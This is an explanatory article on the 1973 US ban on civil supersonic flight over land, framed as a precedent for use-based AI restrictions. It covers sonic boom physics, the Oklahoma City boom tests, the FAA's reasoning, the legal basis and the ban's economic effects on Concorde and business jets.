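# The US ban on overland supersonic flight as a model for restricting uses of AI

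## What did the 1973 rule forbid, and how does a sonic boom reach the ground?

A sonic boom is the thunder-like noise that people on the ground hear when an aircraft passes overhead faster than sound. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, limited aircraft speeds to protect the public from that noise. The rule took effect on 27 April 1973 (Environmental Law Reporter, *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation*, 1973) and is now section 91.817 in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The ban was still in force on 9 July 2026, a week after the agency published a proposed replacement, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

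The 1973 rule left supersonic aircraft legal and restricted only how people flew them. People who want to limit some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) look for precedents like this because they face a similar choice between restricting the technology itself and letting people build it but forbidding certain uses. There are now more than fifty years of experience from which to judge the rule's results.

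### What the rule bars and what it leaves legal

The main provision of section 91.817 forbids flying a civil aircraft faster than Mach 1 anywhere in the United States without a special permit, according to *Operating Noise Limits* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it, so Mach 1 is the speed of sound, about 750 miles per hour at sea level and lower in the cold air at cruising height.

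The ban, usually described as covering supersonic flight "over land", also covers the territorial seas, the strip of ocean next to the coast. The FAA's 1970 proposal left those waters out, but the agency deleted the exclusion after several commenters asked what it intended. In its notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, the FAA promised the territorial seas the same protection as the land.

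The rule does not stop a company from designing, building or selling a supersonic aircraft, or a pilot from flying one below Mach 1. Over the high seas, the aircraft may fly at any speed. Concorde, the British-French airliner, operated within these limits by flying supersonic only on routes over water. The FAA never let it exceed Mach 1 in the United States.

The rule does not cover military aircraft. When a commenter asked the FAA to include them, the agency replied that the statute on which it mainly relied gave it authority over civil aircraft only. The armed forces set their own limits. According to the Department of Defense Noise Working Group's *Sonic Boom* (2024), supersonic flights over land must stay above 30,000 feet unless they take place in specially designated airspace, which generally has very few people under it. Over water, they must stay above 10,000 feet and at least 15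 miles from shore whenever possible. Some Americans, mostly those who live near the training ranges, have therefore continued to hear booms since 1973.

The remaining exception is the special flight authorization, an FAA permit for a named aircraft to exceed Mach 1 in a set test area. The applicant must specify the number of flights, the dates and the time of day, show that no measurable boom will reach the ground outside the area, and explain why the flight cannot safely or properly take place over the ocean. The acceptable purposes are, broadly, proving that an aircraft is airworthy, measuring its noise or boom, and finding ways to reduce the boom. Carrying passengers is not an acceptable purpose. An operator whose tests have already shown that no measurable boom reaches the surface may apply to fly outside the test area under the same conditions.

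In 1973 several commenters wanted even these permits removed. The FAA refused because that would amount to abandoning the technology, which was "not a rational substitute for its controlled growth". It also rejected a suggestion from commenters on the other side to use regular airline routes as experimental boom corridors, which would have made the public bear the risk of the experiment. The resulting rule is a use-based restriction, meaning one that limits how, where or by whom a technology is used but leaves it legal to build or own.

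Under the original rule, an aircraft over international waters could legally send a boom onto an American beach. *Supersonic Aircraft Operations in the United States*, by the FAA attorney Karen Petronis (2016), describes how the agency closed this gap. After Concorde began flying to American airports, noise monitors at Shark River, New Jersey, picked up a boom from an airplane 19 miles off the coast. The operator voluntarily agreed to stay below supersonic speed within 25 miles of shore, and in 1978 the FAA imposed a similar condition on all operators. Under what is now section 91.817(b), an aircraft capable of exceeding Mach 1 may use an American airport only if its crew has and follows flight limitations that keep any boom from reaching the surface of the United States.

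The FAA could not impose a speed limit in international airspace, so it attached its condition to landing and taking off. Paragraph (a) of the rule limits speed, while paragraph (b) covers the boom itself. Some manufacturers later read (b) as permission to fly faster than sound over the country as long as no boom reached the ground. Petronis rejected that reading because the FAA had added (b) to widen the protection, without changing the speed limit in (a).

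### How the boom forms and where it lands

An aircraft pushes air aside, creating pressure waves that spread outward at the speed of sound. Below Mach 1 these waves travel ahead of the aircraft, but above Mach 1 the aircraft outruns them and they pile up into shock waves, thin fronts where the pressure jumps almost instantly. Each part that disturbs the flow, such as the canopy, engine inlets, wings and tail, produces its own shock wave.

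Those shocks merge on the way down. *Sonic Boom*, a technical survey by Maglieri and Plotkin, describes flights in which an instrumented aircraft measured the air around the XB-70, a large supersonic aircraft flying at Mach 1.5 and 37,000 feet. A few thousand feet from the XB-70, the instruments recorded many separate pressure peaks, but most of these had disappeared by ground level. The shocks merge because air in the high-pressure part of a wave is slightly warmer than its surroundings and is itself moving forward, so that part of the wave travels a little faster and catches up with whatever lies ahead. Given enough distance, only two shocks remain, one from the nose and one from the tail.

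When a sonic boom reaches the ground, the air pressure there rises suddenly, falls steadily to somewhat below normal, and then suddenly returns to normal. On a graph this looks like a capital N, so engineers call it an N-wave. People hear the two sudden jumps but not the steady fall between them. If the jumps arrive less than about a tenth of a second apart, they sound like a single bang. A long aircraft at high altitude spaces them further apart, producing the double boom people remember from the Space Shuttle.

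A supersonic aircraft produces a boom for as long as it stays supersonic, not only at the moment it "breaks the sound barrier". Its shocks trail behind it, and everyone they sweep over hears the boom once, between 2 and 60 seconds after the aircraft has passed. The strip they cover, which engineers call the boom carpet, is about one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. At 50,000 feet the strip is 50 miles wide, so a 2,000-mile supersonic flight would expose roughly 100,000 square miles of ground to the boom. Almost none of the people living there would be passengers, so the boom is an externality, a harm that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it.

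The primary boom, which travels straight down from the aircraft, reaches the ground inside this strip. It is strongest beneath the flight path and weakens toward the sides. Sound moves faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the descending shocks upward, so beyond some distance to the side they don't reach the surface. Maglieri and Plotkin put that distance at about 28 nautical miles from the flight path for an aircraft at 60,000 feet in a typical atmosphere. People near the edge of the strip hear a low rumble.

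There may be a secondary boom beyond the edge of the primary one, after a quiet gap. Some of the shock energy travels upward, either directly from the aircraft or after bouncing off the ground, and warmer layers and winds high in the atmosphere bend it back down. It can reach the ground as far as 85 nautical miles from the track. By then it is weak and so low in pitch that people generally cannot hear it, though it can visibly shake a building. The Department of Defense Noise Working Group reports a very negative response to Concorde's secondary booms in New England, which led to further restrictions on the aircraft. Maglieri and Plotkin considered secondary booms more of a curiosity than a source of serious complaint, but the residents' reaction seems the better evidence. The FAA now also traces the 1978 offshore rule to secondary booms, although the aircraft that Petronis describes off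 Shark River was close enough for its primary boom to have reached the beach.

When a supersonic aircraft accelerates, dives or turns, shocks it released at different moments can reach the same spot together. This produces a focus boom, with a peak pressure two to five times that of the ordinary boom. The focus boom covers an area on the order of hundreds of square feet, while the ordinary boom's carpet covers hundreds of square miles. But every aircraft must accelerate to go supersonic, so a focus boom can occur on any supersonic flight, near the place where the aircraft passes Mach 1.

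Some supersonic flights produce no boom on the ground. At 30,000 feet, where the air may be 49 degrees below zero Fahrenheit, an aircraft flying at 680 miles per hour is supersonic. That speed is slower than sound in the warmer air at the surface, so the aircraft's shock waves bend upward before they reach the ground. Flying this way, at high altitude and only slightly faster than sound, is called Mach cutoff. Section 91.817(a) forbids it anyway. The rule limits speed as a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A pilot can read a Mach number off an instrument but has no such reading for the noise in a town below. As a result, the rule also forbids flights that would do no harm. Petronis wrote in 2016 that an operator relying on Mach cutoff over the United States violates the regulation, even if no boom reaches the ground.

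### Overpressure and loudness

A regulator can also set a performance standard, which limits the result and lets the regulated party choose how to meet the limit. For sonic booms, the standard would limit the boom's strength at the ground, and an operator could comply by flying higher, using Mach cutoff or flying an aircraft of a different shape. *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note, classes the FAA's 2026 proposal as a performance standard. Two units for measuring the boom are in common use.

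Overpressure is the sudden rise in air pressure when a boom arrives, given in pounds per square foot (psf). The numbers are small. Normal air pressure at sea level is about 2,116 psf, and a typical boom adds one or two, roughly the change that a person feels riding an elevator down two or three floors. The elevator takes several seconds over it, and the boom takes a few thousandths of one. NASA's *Sonic Booms* (2003), a fact sheet from the US space agency, lists typical values:

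| Aircraft | Speed | Altitude (feet) | Overpressure (psf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-104 fighter | Mach 1.93 | 48,000 | 0.8 |
| SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft | Mach 3 | 80,000 | 0.9 |
| Space Shuttle, on landing approach | Mach 1.5 | 60,000 | 1.25 |
| Concorde | Mach 2 | 52,000 | 1.94 |

Above about Mach 1.3, going faster changes the strength of the shock only slightly, which is one reason the faster SR-71 made a weaker boom than Concorde. The aircraft's size, weight and altitude matter more than its speed. In a uniform atmosphere, the strength of the shock falls with the three-quarters power of distance, so doubling the distance reduces it to about 59 percent. Turbulence near the ground can then turn a boom of 1 psf into one of 0.5 psf or 2 psf.

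Overpressure helps predict a boom's effect on windows and plaster, but it is a poor guide to what people hear. Most of a boom's energy lies at frequencies of 0.1 to 100 hertz, much of it below the roughly 20 hertz where human hearing starts. The audible part comes from the steepness of the pressure jumps. A boom that reaches its peak pressure in one thousandth of a second is a sharp crack, while one that takes eight thousandths to reach the same peak sounds duller and bothers people less.

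Perceived loudness (PLdB), a decibel scale weighted to match how loud a sound seems to people, captures this difference. In McCurdy (1994), *Subjective Response to Sonic Booms Having Different Shapes, Rise Times, and Durations*, 36 people at a NASA laboratory rated the loudness of 150 simulated booms, and another 36 rated how annoying the same booms were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the loudness ratings correlated 0.61 with peak overpressure and 0.97 with PLdB. The annoyance ratings gave almost the same figures. Adding a boom's rise time or wave shape to its PLdB did not improve the prediction.

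Aircraft designers can use that finding by shaping an aircraft so that its shocks do not fully merge, which slows the rise in pressure and removes most of the high frequencies. An article in Acoustics Today, a magazine on the science of sound, calls the result a "thump". For scale, Dourado (2023) guesses in *50 years of silence*, a polemic against the ban, that the boom of a cruising F-18 fighter is about 100 PLdB and that Concorde's was perhaps five decibels louder.

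McCurdy's booth reproduced booms as people hear them outdoors. Indoors, low frequencies that the ear misses make windows, doors and crockery rattle, which can bother people more than the boom itself. In 1965 tests that the Department of Defense Noise Working Group cites, listeners outdoors found a boom of 2.3 psf as annoying as an ordinary jet flyover of 96 decibels on an older noise scale. Listeners indoors found a boom of the same strength, measured outside, as annoying as a flyover of 113 decibels.

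## Why did the government ban a speed instead of setting a noise limit?

In the 1960s the US government was funding the development of a supersonic airliner, usually called the supersonic transport (SST). Planners expected it to fly over American cities, so they ran several series of test flights to learn how strong a boom people on the ground would accept. The largest series was over Oklahoma City in 1964. The tests showed that booms bothered people, but did not produce a limit the FAA could write into a regulation.

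### The Oklahoma City tests

From 3 February to the end of July 1964, aircraft flew a fixed track across the Oklahoma City area at supersonic speed up to eight times a day, in the morning and early afternoon. They produced 1,253 booms over an area where, according to Time's *Aviation Boom Town*, about 750,000 people lived. The National Opinion Research Center, a survey institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed residents. Its study director's report, *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965), describes a schedule meant to imitate regular airline service.

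The organizers planned booms of 1.5 psf for most of the study, which was the maximum they had set for the American SST in cruise. For the last seven weeks they planned booms of 2.0 psf, the maximum for the short period in which the plane would accelerate past Mach 1. Most of the booms were weaker than planned, partly because of the atmosphere. In the first 11 weeks, only 16 percent of the booms within 8 miles of the flight track reached 1.5 psf.

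Interviewers questioned the same adults after 11 weeks of booms, again eight weeks later, and at the end. They started with 3,135 people living up to 16 miles from the flight track, and 2,852 completed all three interviews. People who favor or oppose a government program may slant their answers, so the interviewers presented the survey as a general one about life in the area and asked about other local problems too. Only 5 percent of residents had heard of the survey beforehand, although almost 70 percent knew the purpose of the flights. In each of the second and third rounds, the interviewers also questioned about 200 people who were new to the survey. Their answers matched the others', so repeated questioning does not seem to have changed what people said.

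| | First interview | Second interview | Third interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median boom within 8 miles of the track (psf) | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| "More than a little" annoyed | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Thought they could accept eight booms a day indefinitely | 91% | 81% | 73% |

After six months, about 27 percent of the people in these results said they could not learn to live with the booms. The share was 29 percent among those living within 8 miles of the track and 14 percent among those 12 to 16 miles away. Almost everyone reported some interference with daily life, mainly rattling houses. The next most common complaint was being startled or frightened, which 40 percent of those nearest the track mentioned. When interviewers asked people what they most disliked about their area, without mentioning booms, 12 percent named the booms, almost as many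 as named dangerous traffic.

The FAA's complaint office recorded 12,400 calls. Fewer than 5 percent of the residents surveyed had called, and 70 percent did not know where to call. Even among those who were seriously annoyed, only about one in twelve had called. Counting complaints would therefore have badly understated the annoyance. Some complaints were also hard to believe. Time reported that one woman blamed the booms for shrinking her furniture and that a farmer said his hens had lost interest in laying.

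Residents filed 4,530 claims for damage during and after the flights, and 38 percent of those surveyed believed that a boom had damaged their home. Engineers found no discernible damage in the test houses that the FAA had rented and fitted with instruments, though they inferred that the vibration had sped up hairline cracks in the paint in two of them. The belief in damage still mattered, since 86 percent of the people who complained held it. Near Edwards Air Force Base in California, where residents heard an average of seven booms a day, people filed only 18 claims in two years.

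Borsky's main results probably made the public look less tolerant than it was, because he excluded the roughly 29 percent of residents who thought it improper to complain even when annoyed. He suspected that they were hiding their feelings, and leaving them out reduced the group behind the percentages to 2,033. They had reported less annoyance than the rest, so including them would have lowered the annoyance figures and probably the 27 percent as well. Other features of the test tended to make the public look more tolerant. There were no night flights, and by the last interview almost everyone knew that the booms would stop after July, whereas an airline would have offered no end date.

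The reason acceptance fell is also unclear. Borsky thought the main cause was the stronger booms. He compared groups who had heard booms of about the same strength at different stages of the study, using people near the track in the first period, people at middle distance in the second and people farthest away in the third. In these groups, 38, 37 and 36 percent were seriously annoyed. This is good evidence that the strength of the boom mattered more than the number of weeks people had been hearing it. But according to an official commentary printed with the report, the booms in one part of July were deliberately made weaker, with no apparent effect on public reaction. Organized opposition had also grown during the test, and the Air Force had brought in a fighter, the F-101, with a particularly sharp boom. If annoyance builds up over time, a six-month test cannot show what people would accept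 for decades.

People's opinions of the project also made a large difference. Among residents who thought that the country needed an SST and that booms over their city were unavoidable, 92 percent said at the end that they could accept eight booms a day. Among those who believed neither, 57 percent did. Borsky saw this as a reason for better public information. It also meant that a regulator could not determine an acceptable level from the pressure measurements, because people differed on whether the same boom was acceptable for reasons that had little to do with its strength.

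In the commentary, the FAA official in charge of developing the SST and the other writers asked how large a majority would have to find a level of boom acceptable before the government could call it acceptable to the public. Further measurement could not answer that question. At Oklahoma City, a regulator who thought a three-quarters majority was enough could have approved booms of about 1.5 psf. One who would accept serious annoyance only among a small minority could not have approved even the booms in the weakest phase of the test, which seriously annoyed more than a third of the people counted in the results.

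The government ran other trials before and after this one, including 150 supersonic flights over St. Louis in 1961 and 1962, 49 over Chicago in 1965, and a series of experiments at Edwards in 1966. Engineers also tested how buildings respond to booms at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Damage required much stronger booms than an airliner would make. Concorde's boom was under 2 psf. The Heritage Foundation's *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again*, an argument against the ban from a conservative think tank, cites findings that repeated booms of 5 psf may chip the paint on plasterboard ceilings and that badly mounted glass chips at 12.1 psf.

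### From the tests to the rule

Opposition soon became national. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which campaigned against the SST through newspaper advertisements and, in 1970, a paperback handbook. The league broadened the complaint of people under a few test tracks into an issue for everyone who might live under an airline route. It is hard to say how much its campaign influenced the rule, because the FAA's notices summarize the public comments without naming the people who sent them, and government officials were already worried about public reaction in 1964.

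In *Public Law 90-411* (July 1968), Congress told the FAA to protect the public from "unnecessary aircraft noise and sonic boom" by writing the rules it found necessary for their "control and abatement". Sperry (1973), in *Review and Analysis of Present and Planned FAA Noise Regulatory Actions*, a staff study for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), attributes the law to two pressures. People near airports wanted relief from jet noise, and the aviation industry feared that their hostility would limit its growth.

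In a bulletin of 5 January 1970, before it proposed a rule, the FAA (1970) told its staff that it would prohibit civil supersonic flights whose booms people on the ground could hear, until technology could reduce the boom to a level the public would accept. It hoped that progress would eventually make the restriction unnecessary. The FAA formally proposed the rule that April in *Civil Aircraft Sonic Boom* (1970). Congress cancelled the American SST in May 1971, according to NASA's history of the period, and the FAA issued the final rule in March 1973.

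The government was already proposing the ban in January and April 1970, when the American supersonic airliner had not yet been cancelled and would have been subject to the same rule. This counts against the view of some critics, including the Heritage Foundation, that the rule originated as a way to save face against Concorde after the United States lost the race to build a supersonic airliner. The cancellation may still have made the rule easier to finish, since by 1973 no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner on order.

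### Why the agency chose Mach 1

In its 1970 proposal, the FAA said its objective was to protect the environment from sonic booms, not to ban "supersonic speeds per se." The proposal already offered permits for flights outside the test areas if they were proven boom-free, because Mach cutoff can keep a boom from reaching the ground. The agency considered limiting the ban to populated areas but rejected the idea because people move, so no general definition of a populated area would stay accurate.

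The proposal's main reason for restricting flights was that no acceptable boom level had been established. After a decade of federal research, scientists understood well how booms form and travel, but they had not identified a level below which the public would find them "tolerable" or "acceptable". The FAA doubted that researchers could soon find such a level from boom pressure alone. People's reactions also depended on background noise, age, health, past experience and opinions, and the atmosphere made the boom itself partly random.

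Several people who commented on the proposal asked the FAA to regulate the boom instead of speed. The agency replied in its 1973 Federal Register notice that nobody had a basis for setting an acceptable overpressure, or could predict and control booms well enough to be sure that an aircraft would stay within a limit. It also doubted that it could enforce a limit fairly, because flight crews could not sense their own boom on the ground. The Mach number, by contrast, gave crews a "clear and unambiguous indicator of violation".

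Better models and instruments could solve the two practical problems, prediction and monitoring. Agreeing on an acceptable level of boom was different, because it required a judgment about how much annoyance some people may impose on others. The government had measured the harm in detail, but nobody had agreed on a noise limit. The FAA avoided that judgment by setting the limit at Mach 1. An aircraft makes no boom below that speed, so the agency could protect people without deciding how much boom was too much.

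The FAA pointed out that the industry had done no better. No company asking for permission to create "acceptable" booms had offered evidence for a particular overpressure, shown that it could control overpressure in flight, or shown that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance. McCurdy's later loudness tests showed that the agency was right to doubt that measure, so an overpressure limit written in 1973 would have regulated the wrong quantity.

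One commenter wanted the FAA to allow any boom that did not "create damage" to people, property or the environment. The agency refused, partly because such a rule would be vague and hard to enforce and partly because it would permit a great deal of annoyance short of damage. Critics are right that it takes high pressures to crack glass, but the FAA had set out to prevent the disturbance itself. At Oklahoma City, booms seriously annoyed more than half of the people in the main results while doing almost no damage to the instrumented houses.

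The FAA also decided that a pressure change would count as a boom if instruments could detect it, even if people could not hear it. The agency reasoned that audibility varies from person to person, and that a boom too weak to notice on the day of a test might be noticeable in different weather. It therefore wrote "measurable" overpressure into the conditions for the permits. The 1973 rule thus did contain a limit on booms, but it applied only to operators seeking an exception, and the limit was roughly zero.

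The FAA also put the burden of proof on whoever proposed a potentially harmful activity, and it called supersonic flight a privilege that depended on controlling its effects. A commenter warned that nobody would finance a small supersonic aircraft if its makers could not know in advance whether the FAA would let it fly. The agency answered that manufacturers must weigh that risk against the market, because otherwise the risk would shift to the public, who might be disturbed by the flights. This answer was consistent with the FAA's position on the burden of proof, but it meant that a company had to build an aircraft before it could learn what standard the aircraft had to meet.

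The FAA admitted there was no emergency in 1973, since no supersonic airliner was yet in service. It acted early so that companies would not make "major technological decisions" believing that regular booms over land might one day be legal. It also hoped to push manufacturers toward alternatives, such as wings that let aircraft cruise efficiently near the speed of sound. The agency agreed with commenters that it should review the rule and lift any restriction that proved unnecessary, but the regulation set no date or procedure for a review.

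For the aircraft of the time, the choice between a speed limit and a noise limit made little difference. Any noise limit strict enough to spare most people serious annoyance would have kept both Concorde and the planned American SST from flying supersonic over land. The choice mattered for later aircraft with weaker booms, which could have met a noise limit but were still barred from supersonic flight over land.

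The FAA had just written a noise limit for ordinary jets under the same law. The rule took effect in December 1969 and set maximum noise levels for new types of subsonic aircraft at three points: under the approach, under the takeoff path and to the side of the runway. It used a decibel scale that researchers had built from extensive tests of how people hear aircraft. As Sperry recounts, the FAA said only that the permitted levels were as low as was economically reasonable and technically practicable, not that they were acceptable to people living near an airport. It left airport owners free to demand less noise.

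The FAA could set a noise limit for ordinary jets without first agreeing on an acceptable level, which weakens its main argument about booms. Two differences explain much of why it treated booms differently. First, manufacturers already knew how to make ordinary jets quieter, so the FAA could base its limit on what good engineering achieved. They did not know how to reliably make a boom quieter, and a limit based on the best available technology would have allowed the SST's boom. Second, people under a supersonic route could not have turned to their state or city for protection, because the federal government alone regulates aircraft in flight, as Congress had recognized in 1968.

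### Did the law allow a ban?

Opponents of the ban can also object on legal grounds. The 1968 law referred to controlling and abating booms, which suggests reducing them, and to protecting the public from "unnecessary" ones, which implies that some might be necessary. It also required the FAA to consider whether each rule was economically reasonable, technically practicable and appropriate for the type of aircraft. A rule that stopped all supersonic airline service over the country, regardless of how loud the boom was, seems to give that wording little weight.

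The 1968 law required the FAA to consider economic reasonableness, along with safety, the available research and other factors, but it did not say that cost should decide the matter. In its 1970 proposal, the FAA cited studies forecasting that 500 to 800 supersonic transports would be in operation by 1990. It concluded that this demand would make the aircraft profitable even without supersonic flights over populated land, so it called such flights economically "unnecessary" in the sense of the law.

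By 1973 that forecast was out of date, because it assumed a large fleet of SSTs and the American aircraft at the center of it had never been built. In its final notice, the FAA made the ban permanent without estimating the cost again, which is the strongest part of the economic objection. A new estimate might still have led the agency to the same answer, since the Oklahoma City results had not changed and a court would have had little basis in the text for overruling it.

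Congress had meanwhile changed the law in the public's favor. The Noise Control Act of 1972 removed the word "unnecessary," made protecting the "public health and welfare" the purpose of the FAA's noise rules, and let the EPA propose rules to the FAA. It kept the requirement to consider economic reasonableness. Sperry, writing four months after the boom rule came out, thought the rule should effectively protect public health and welfare from routine booms. But he noted that nobody had yet officially quantified the new standard, and that it did not necessarily override the older concerns with safety, cost and technology.

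The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Controlling aircraft noise and sonic boom*, keeps this structure, and opponents of repealing the ban now cite it. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, argued in its comments on the 2026 proposal that allowing supersonic flights over communities defies the FAA's legal duty to protect the public from booms. The FAA does have that duty, but the law requires the rules that the agency's head "deems necessary" and does not prescribe a speed limit. The FAA relies on the same section for its proposal to limit the boom directly. A noise limit that protected people would satisfy the law, as the ban did, so the legal dispute is largely about whether the proposed limit is low enough.

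The FAA is more open to criticism over another instruction in the 1968 law, which critics of the ban seldom mention. Congress told the agency to write the rules it found necessary, but it attached no such condition when it said the agency "shall prescribe" standards for measuring sonic booms. The 1973 rule contained no measurement standard. It did not specify which instruments operators seeking an exception should use, where to place them or how small a reading counted as zero.

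## What did the ban cost, and what did it prevent?

Critics blame the ban for the absence of supersonic airliners today. In *Make America Boom Again*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University, Dourado and Hammond (2016) argue that the ban closed two markets to makers of supersonic aircraft. One was domestic US air travel, which has nearly seven passenger flights for every international one. The other was business jets, the small, expensive product that they say private companies would naturally have started with before building airliners. Blake Scholl, founder of Boom Supersonic, which wants to build a supersonic airliner, makes much the same case.

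Both accounts make an exception for Concorde. Dourado and Hammond think the ban was probably fatal to private supersonic jets but "merely contributed" to Concorde's commercial failure, and Scholl calls Concorde "economically unviable". The claim that the ban killed supersonic travel is therefore mostly about aircraft that nobody built after 1973. For the aircraft that airlines were considering at the time, the claim can be checked against the dates.

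### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1968 | Boeing accepts that its supersonic airliner, the 2707, will have to stay below Mach 1 over land |
| April 1970 | The FAA proposes the ban |
| March 1971 | Congress ends funding for the 2707 |
| January 1973 | Pan American and TWA give up their options to buy Concorde |
| April 1973 | The ban takes effect |
| October 1973 | Arab oil producers begin an embargo, and fuel prices soar |
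| January 1976 | Concorde enters airline service |

Congress ended the 2707, the American supersonic transport, two years before the ban took effect. The fullest account of the cancellation is in *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress. The House voted 217 to 203 to remove the project's funding, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. By then the country had spent about $1 billion on the project.

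Boeing's supersonic airliner project had problems unrelated to flying over land. Two early FAA-sponsored studies found "no direct economic justification" for it. Boeing had to abandon its original design because the movable wings were too complex and added 25 tons. The supersonic airliners that engineers were designing around 1970 would have cost 35 to 45 percent more to operate than equivalent ordinary jets. Opponents also feared airport noise and damage to the ozone layer, though later research found they had greatly overstated the danger to the ozone layer. According to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, Senator William Proxmire argued that if the government's loan to the project was such a good investment, Boeing should go to the banks instead. There was some demand, since airlines and other customers had reserved 122 aircraft.

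The sonic boom did hurt the 2707, but not through the ban. Public reaction to the FAA's test flights convinced Boeing that the aircraft could fly supersonic only over water, which removed about a third of the trips assumed in the original market forecasts. Boeing accepted this limit about two years before the FAA proposed a rule.

Dourado and Hammond count more than 70 orders for Concorde before the oil crisis, most of them options that an airline could drop. Pan American and TWA, the two American airlines whose example mattered most, gave up their options at the end of January 1973, almost three months before the ban took effect and more than eight months before the oil embargo. Pan American's option had particular weight because its announcement in June 1963 had prompted President Kennedy to launch the American supersonic airliner program the next day. The oil crisis, to which Dourado and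 Hammond attribute the loss of Concorde's customers, then removed most of those who remained.

The dates show that the ban did not suddenly damage a healthy industry, but they don't rule out that it influenced airlines' decisions about Concorde. The FAA had formally proposed the ban in April 1970, so any airline deciding about Concorde in 1973 had good reason to expect that the plane would not be allowed to fly supersonic across the United States.

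### Concorde's economics

Britain and France built 16 production Concordes. Fourteen entered airline service, with 92 to 100 seats each. The two countries' state airlines bought nine of these at $80 million apiece, and the governments gave them the other five. Even if each Concorde had cost nothing to build, the manufacturers would have had to sell about 41 at that price to recover the $3.25 billion spent on development.

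Concorde was also handicapped by using more fuel per passenger than its competitors. With every seat full, it flew 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon, compared with 46.3 for the Boeing 747 and 53.6 for the DC-10, according to Department of Transportation figures cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. Over the distance from New York to Los Angeles, that comes to about 155 gallons per passenger on Concorde and 53 on a 747. Flying faster lets an airline make more trips with the same aircraft and crew, but it does not save fuel, so the oil crisis hurt Concorde more than its competitors.

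Air France and British Airways charged up to three times the average coach fare for Concorde. They filled about 70 percent of the seats on North Atlantic routes but slightly under half across all routes, which in the late 1970s also included Bahrain, Caracas and Rio de Janeiro. In 1982 Air France suspended its flights from Paris to Washington and Mexico City, which were half empty. British Airways kept flying between London and New York and eventually made money there, but only because it never had to repay the cost of developing the aircraft. Concorde failed on most of the ocean routes where it was free to fly supersonic, and the American ban cannot explain those losses.

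The ban did prevent Concorde from flying to inland US cities at supersonic speed. Below Mach 1 the aircraft burned fuel inefficiently and was hardly faster than an ordinary jet. From January 1979 the Texas airline Braniff flew Concordes at subsonic speed between Washington and Dallas, as an extension of the flights from London and Paris. The aircraft were typically less than half full, and Braniff ended the service in 1980.

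Without the ban, the best new route would probably have been coast to coast. Only on flights longer than about 2,000 nautical miles can a supersonic airliner do twice the work of an ordinary one of the same size, because on shorter trips it spends too much of its time climbing, descending or on the ground. At 1,000 nautical miles its advantage falls to about 60 percent. New York to Los Angeles is about 2,130 nautical miles, just long enough. A few such routes might have sold some more Concordes, but they seem unlikely to have raised sales from nine to more than 41.

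### What the market studies found

Two official studies looked at how many supersonic aircraft airlines and companies would buy. The Office of Technology Assessment examined airliners that might follow Concorde. Two decades later, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and engineering, produced *Commercial Supersonic Technology* (2001) for NASA.

| Study | Aircraft | Supersonic over land? | Forecast demand |
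|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Airliner, 200 to 450 seats | No | About 400 by 2010 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Airliner with an acceptable boom | Yes | "A very much larger market", with no number |
| National Research Council, reviewing earlier studies | Airliner, about 300 seats | No | About 1,000 |
| National Research Council | Business jet, 8 to 15 seats | Yes | At least 200 over ten years |

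The difference between the rows does not measure the cost of the ban. The forecasts with overland flight are for aircraft that people on the ground would tolerate, and nobody could build such an aircraft at the time of either study. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that even the next generation of airliners was unlikely to be quiet enough. Neither study includes a forecast of how many aircraft airlines would buy if the government allowed loud booms.

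A larger market would also have made each aircraft cheaper, because the maker could spread design and tooling costs over more sales. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, better technology cuts supersonic fares by 10 percent, and sales rise from 100 aircraft to 175. The larger production run then cuts fares by about another 7 percent. Opening routes over land could have raised sales and lowered fares in the same way, so the ban may have hurt large airliners as well as business jets.

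Events in the 1990s suggest that the ban was not decisive for the largest supersonic airliners. From 1985 NASA ran a research program for a 300-seat airliner that would fly at Mach 2.4, and it planned to spend about $1.9 billion. The studies behind the forecast of demand for 1,000 aircraft assumed that the airliner would never fly supersonic over land, and that airlines could make a profit by charging only 10 percent extra in coach and 30 percent extra in business and first class. According to the National Research Council, NASA ended the program in 1999 largely because manufacturers would not commit more firmly to building the aircraft. The council suspected that the forecasts were too high, but if they were right, something other than the ban was keeping manufacturers out of a large and legal market.

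The case against the ban is much stronger for business jets than for airliners. Business jet owners care less about cost, and prospective manufacturers told the National Research Council that buyers would pay about twice as much for an aircraft twice as fast. The council called overland flight "essential" for these jets and judged that existing technology already came close to most of what they needed, such as engine efficiency and low weight. The sonic boom was the major barrier to a business jet, whereas an airliner for 100 to 200 passengers would also have needed improvements of about 10 percent in each of the four main factors that determine its economics.

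Dourado and Hammond cite a 2011 survey in which most business jet operators put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero with the ban in place and at 50 percent without it. They also list seven demand forecasts, ranging from 180 to 450 jets over ten years and up to 600 over twenty. Much of this evidence comes from consultants or from companies that hoped to build the jets, and Dourado and Hammond do not say which forecasts assumed an end to the ban. The survey also recorded operators' guesses, not orders. Still, their answers are consistent with the engineering judgment that overland flight mattered most to these aircraft.

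None of these studies isolates the effect of the ban, and no other study seems to have done so. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the rule from the effect of the sonic boom itself. A noise limit would also have stopped aircraft as loud as Concorde, so choosing a speed limit instead made almost no difference until manufacturers could plausibly build something quieter. For business jets, that point came perhaps around 2000, when the council thought the remaining obstacles were manageable. The best estimate from this evidence is that the ban cost little in its first 25 years and may since have prevented a market of a few hundred business jets.

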